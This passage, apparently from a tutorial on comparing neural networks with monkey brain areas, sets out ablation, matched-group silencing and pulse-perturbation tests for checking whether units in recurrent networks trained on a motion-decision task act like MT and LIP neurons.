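A fairer model would have at least two parallel recurrent layers, each receiving the motion signals and connected to the output. After training, the researcher could silence one layer, let the network keep learning, and record its choices trial by trial. If a bias appears and then fades, the network compensates in roughly the way the monkeys did. If the weights are frozen instead, the network cannot relearn, so any immediate recovery must come from activity in the remaining units.

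Researchers can still silence some of the units in a single layer. To imitate an injection in one hemisphere, they should silence only the units that prefer one response. Silencing units for both responses might reduce sensitivity without causing a bias, a result one would not expect from any of these monkey experiments.

### Selectivity and importance in artificial networks

Ablation means removing a unit from a network, usually by setting its activity to zero. In 2018, Ari Morcos and colleagues ablated units in networks that classify images and found that a unit's selectivity for one class was a poor guide to how much its removal lowered accuracy. Bolei Zhou and colleagues confirmed this for overall accuracy the same year, but also found that removing one unit could seriously damage the recognition of particular classes, and that the unit's selectivity helped predict which classes. In the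 motion task, a researcher should therefore report accuracy separately for leftward and rightward motion.

Matthew Leavitt and Morcos later changed selectivity during training instead of removing units afterwards. Discouraging networks from developing class-selective units often left their performance unchanged, and sometimes improved it slightly. The number network stayed accurate without many of its originally tuned units, which is another reason not to assume that tuned units are the important ones.

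These results come from networks with many more units and categories than a motion-decision network, so they may not apply to one. Removing units one at a time also underestimates the importance of a signal that many units share. Suppose 20 units carry independent signals, each with a d′ of 0.5, and the network adds them up:

| Units silenced | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 87% |
| 1 | 86% |
| 10 | 79% |
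| 20 | 50% |

Every unit contributes equally, but a researcher who silenced them individually might conclude that none of them matters.

### Silencing matched groups

To test whether selectivity matters, the researcher compares groups of selective and unselective units that are alike in other respects. This takes five steps:

1. Measure each unit's direction selectivity on one set of videos, using d′ and the b₁ coefficient from the regression on signed coherence.
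2. Form pairs of one selective and one unselective unit with similar average activity and similar variation across trials. Otherwise, the selective group may matter more simply because its units are more active.
3. Silence groups of increasing size, such as 4, 8 and 16 units, and draw many different groups of each size.
4. On new videos, record accuracy for each direction, bias and response time.
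5. Repeat this in every trained network, and treat the networks as the sample.

The number of unselective units limits the size of the groups. By the criterion of Wispinski and colleagues, a network has on average only 16 such units in the convolutional layer and about 35 in the LSTM layer. Using b₁ as the criterion instead would change these numbers.

The result can depend on how the researcher silences a unit. Setting the example convolutional unit to zero changes its activity by nearly 5, about ten times the largest change the motion causes. The network may then fail only because the next layer has never received such an input. Holding the unit at its average activity is safer, because this removes its signal about the motion but keeps its input to the next layer at a normal level.

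An LSTM unit's output h goes to the later layers at the current step and back to the LSTM layer at the next, and the researcher should also test these two routes separately. Holding h constant only in the copy sent to the later layers tests whether they use it directly. To test whether the LSTM layer depends on h to keep the total, the researcher can instead hold constant only the copy sent back to that layer.

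Suppose silencing 16 direction-selective units lowers accuracy from 93% to 78%, and silencing 16 matched unselective units lowers it to 91%. The 13-point difference is evidence that the network uses the direction signal in the selective units. If silencing either group lowers accuracy to 78%, the units matter, but their selectivity doesn't explain why.

### The pulse test

Silencing a group of units can show that the network depends on them, but not whether they store evidence. To test for storage, the researcher runs the network twice on the same video, adds a brief pulse to the MT-like units at one time step of the second run, and subtracts the first run from the second. These networks have no internal noise, so any difference is due to the pulse.

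To make the pulse imitate a moment of stronger rightward motion, the researcher raises units with a positive b₁ and lowers units with a negative b₁, each in proportion to its usual response. The changes should stay within the units' normal range, which is a few tenths at most for the example convolutional unit. Adding the pulse after the convolution has an advantage over changing the dots, because extra dots would remain in the four-frame input for several steps. As in the earlier tests, the researcher should hold the action at "wait" in both runs.

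Suppose the pulse shifts the activity of each of three later units by 10. The shift then develops as follows:

| Unit | At the pulse | 1 step later | 2 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulates | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Loses half at each step | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Follows the current sample | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The shift in the accumulator lasts because later evidence adds to a total that already includes the pulse. In general, the shift after k steps is 10 · u^k, where u is the fraction that the unit keeps at each step. With u = 0.9, the shift is still 8.1 after two steps, so the researcher needs to follow it for longer to tell the unit from a perfect accumulator. After ten steps, the shift has fallen to 3.5.

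After perturbing an LSTM unit, the researcher should measure the shift in its cell state c, because a shift that lasts in c could appear to fade in the output h.

The next step is to follow the pulse's effect through the later layers to the probabilities of "left", "right" and "wait". A shift may last in the LSTM layer without affecting the response. For example, if two LSTM units both shift by 10 and their weights to the next unit are 0.3 and −0.3, their contributions cancel out. The researcher should also follow a weighted sum over the whole layer, with weights fitted to trials without a pulse, in case the total moves from one unit to another.

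Finally, the researcher lets the network respond at any time and adds pulses at different times. A pulse towards "right" should make the network choose "right" more often and sooner, and slow its remaining "left" choices. In an extrema detector, a pulse affects current or later behaviour only if it brings the current sample to the trigger level.

To imitate LIP stimulation, the researcher adds a constant amount to the LIP-like units at each step of the trial. Adding 10 per step to the c of a perfect accumulator builds up to 10, 20 and 30 over the first three steps, so it acts like extra motion. Adding 10 only to the copy of h that feeds the later layers shifts that copy by a constant 10, which is closer to the effect Hanks and colleagues inferred.

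A related test can locate the decision threshold. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* reports that silencing the superior colliculus raised the firing of LIP neurons just before the choice from 20.6 to 26.4 spikes per second. LIP activity also built up for longer before the monkey responded, which suggests that the threshold lies downstream of LIP. In a network, the researcher can bias the output layer slightly towards "wait". If the threshold lies after the LSTM layer, the network should respond later and with higher LSTM activity.

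### Results that would count against the analogy

Researchers should decide in advance which results would lead them to withdraw the comparison with MT or LIP:

| Test | Expected if the analogy holds | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Silence selective MT-like units | Large loss of sensitivity to motion | No more loss than from matched unselective units |
| Add a "right" pulse to MT-like units | More and faster "right" choices | No change, or more "left" choices |
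| Follow the pulse in LIP-like units | A shift that lasts for most of a normal decision | A shift that disappears at the next step |
| Add a constant to the output of LIP-like units for "right" | More and faster "right" choices | No change in choices or response times |
| Silence LIP-like units for "right" | Fewer "right" choices, at least at first | More "right" choices |

A perturbation may have no effect because it was too small. If a small pulse in the MT-like units has no effect, the researcher should increase it up to the limit of the units' normal activity before concluding that the network's output doesn't depend on them. A small effect on choices from the LIP-like units is not evidence against the analogy, since stimulating LIP shifted choices only as much as a 1 or 2% change in motion coherence would.

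The third test is the most informative about accumulation. If the shift disappears from each LIP-like unit at the next step but lasts in the weighted sum over the layer, the layer accumulates evidence and the claim about single units fails. If it disappears from both, the layer isn't accumulating that evidence, even if its average activity closely resembles a ramp in LIP.
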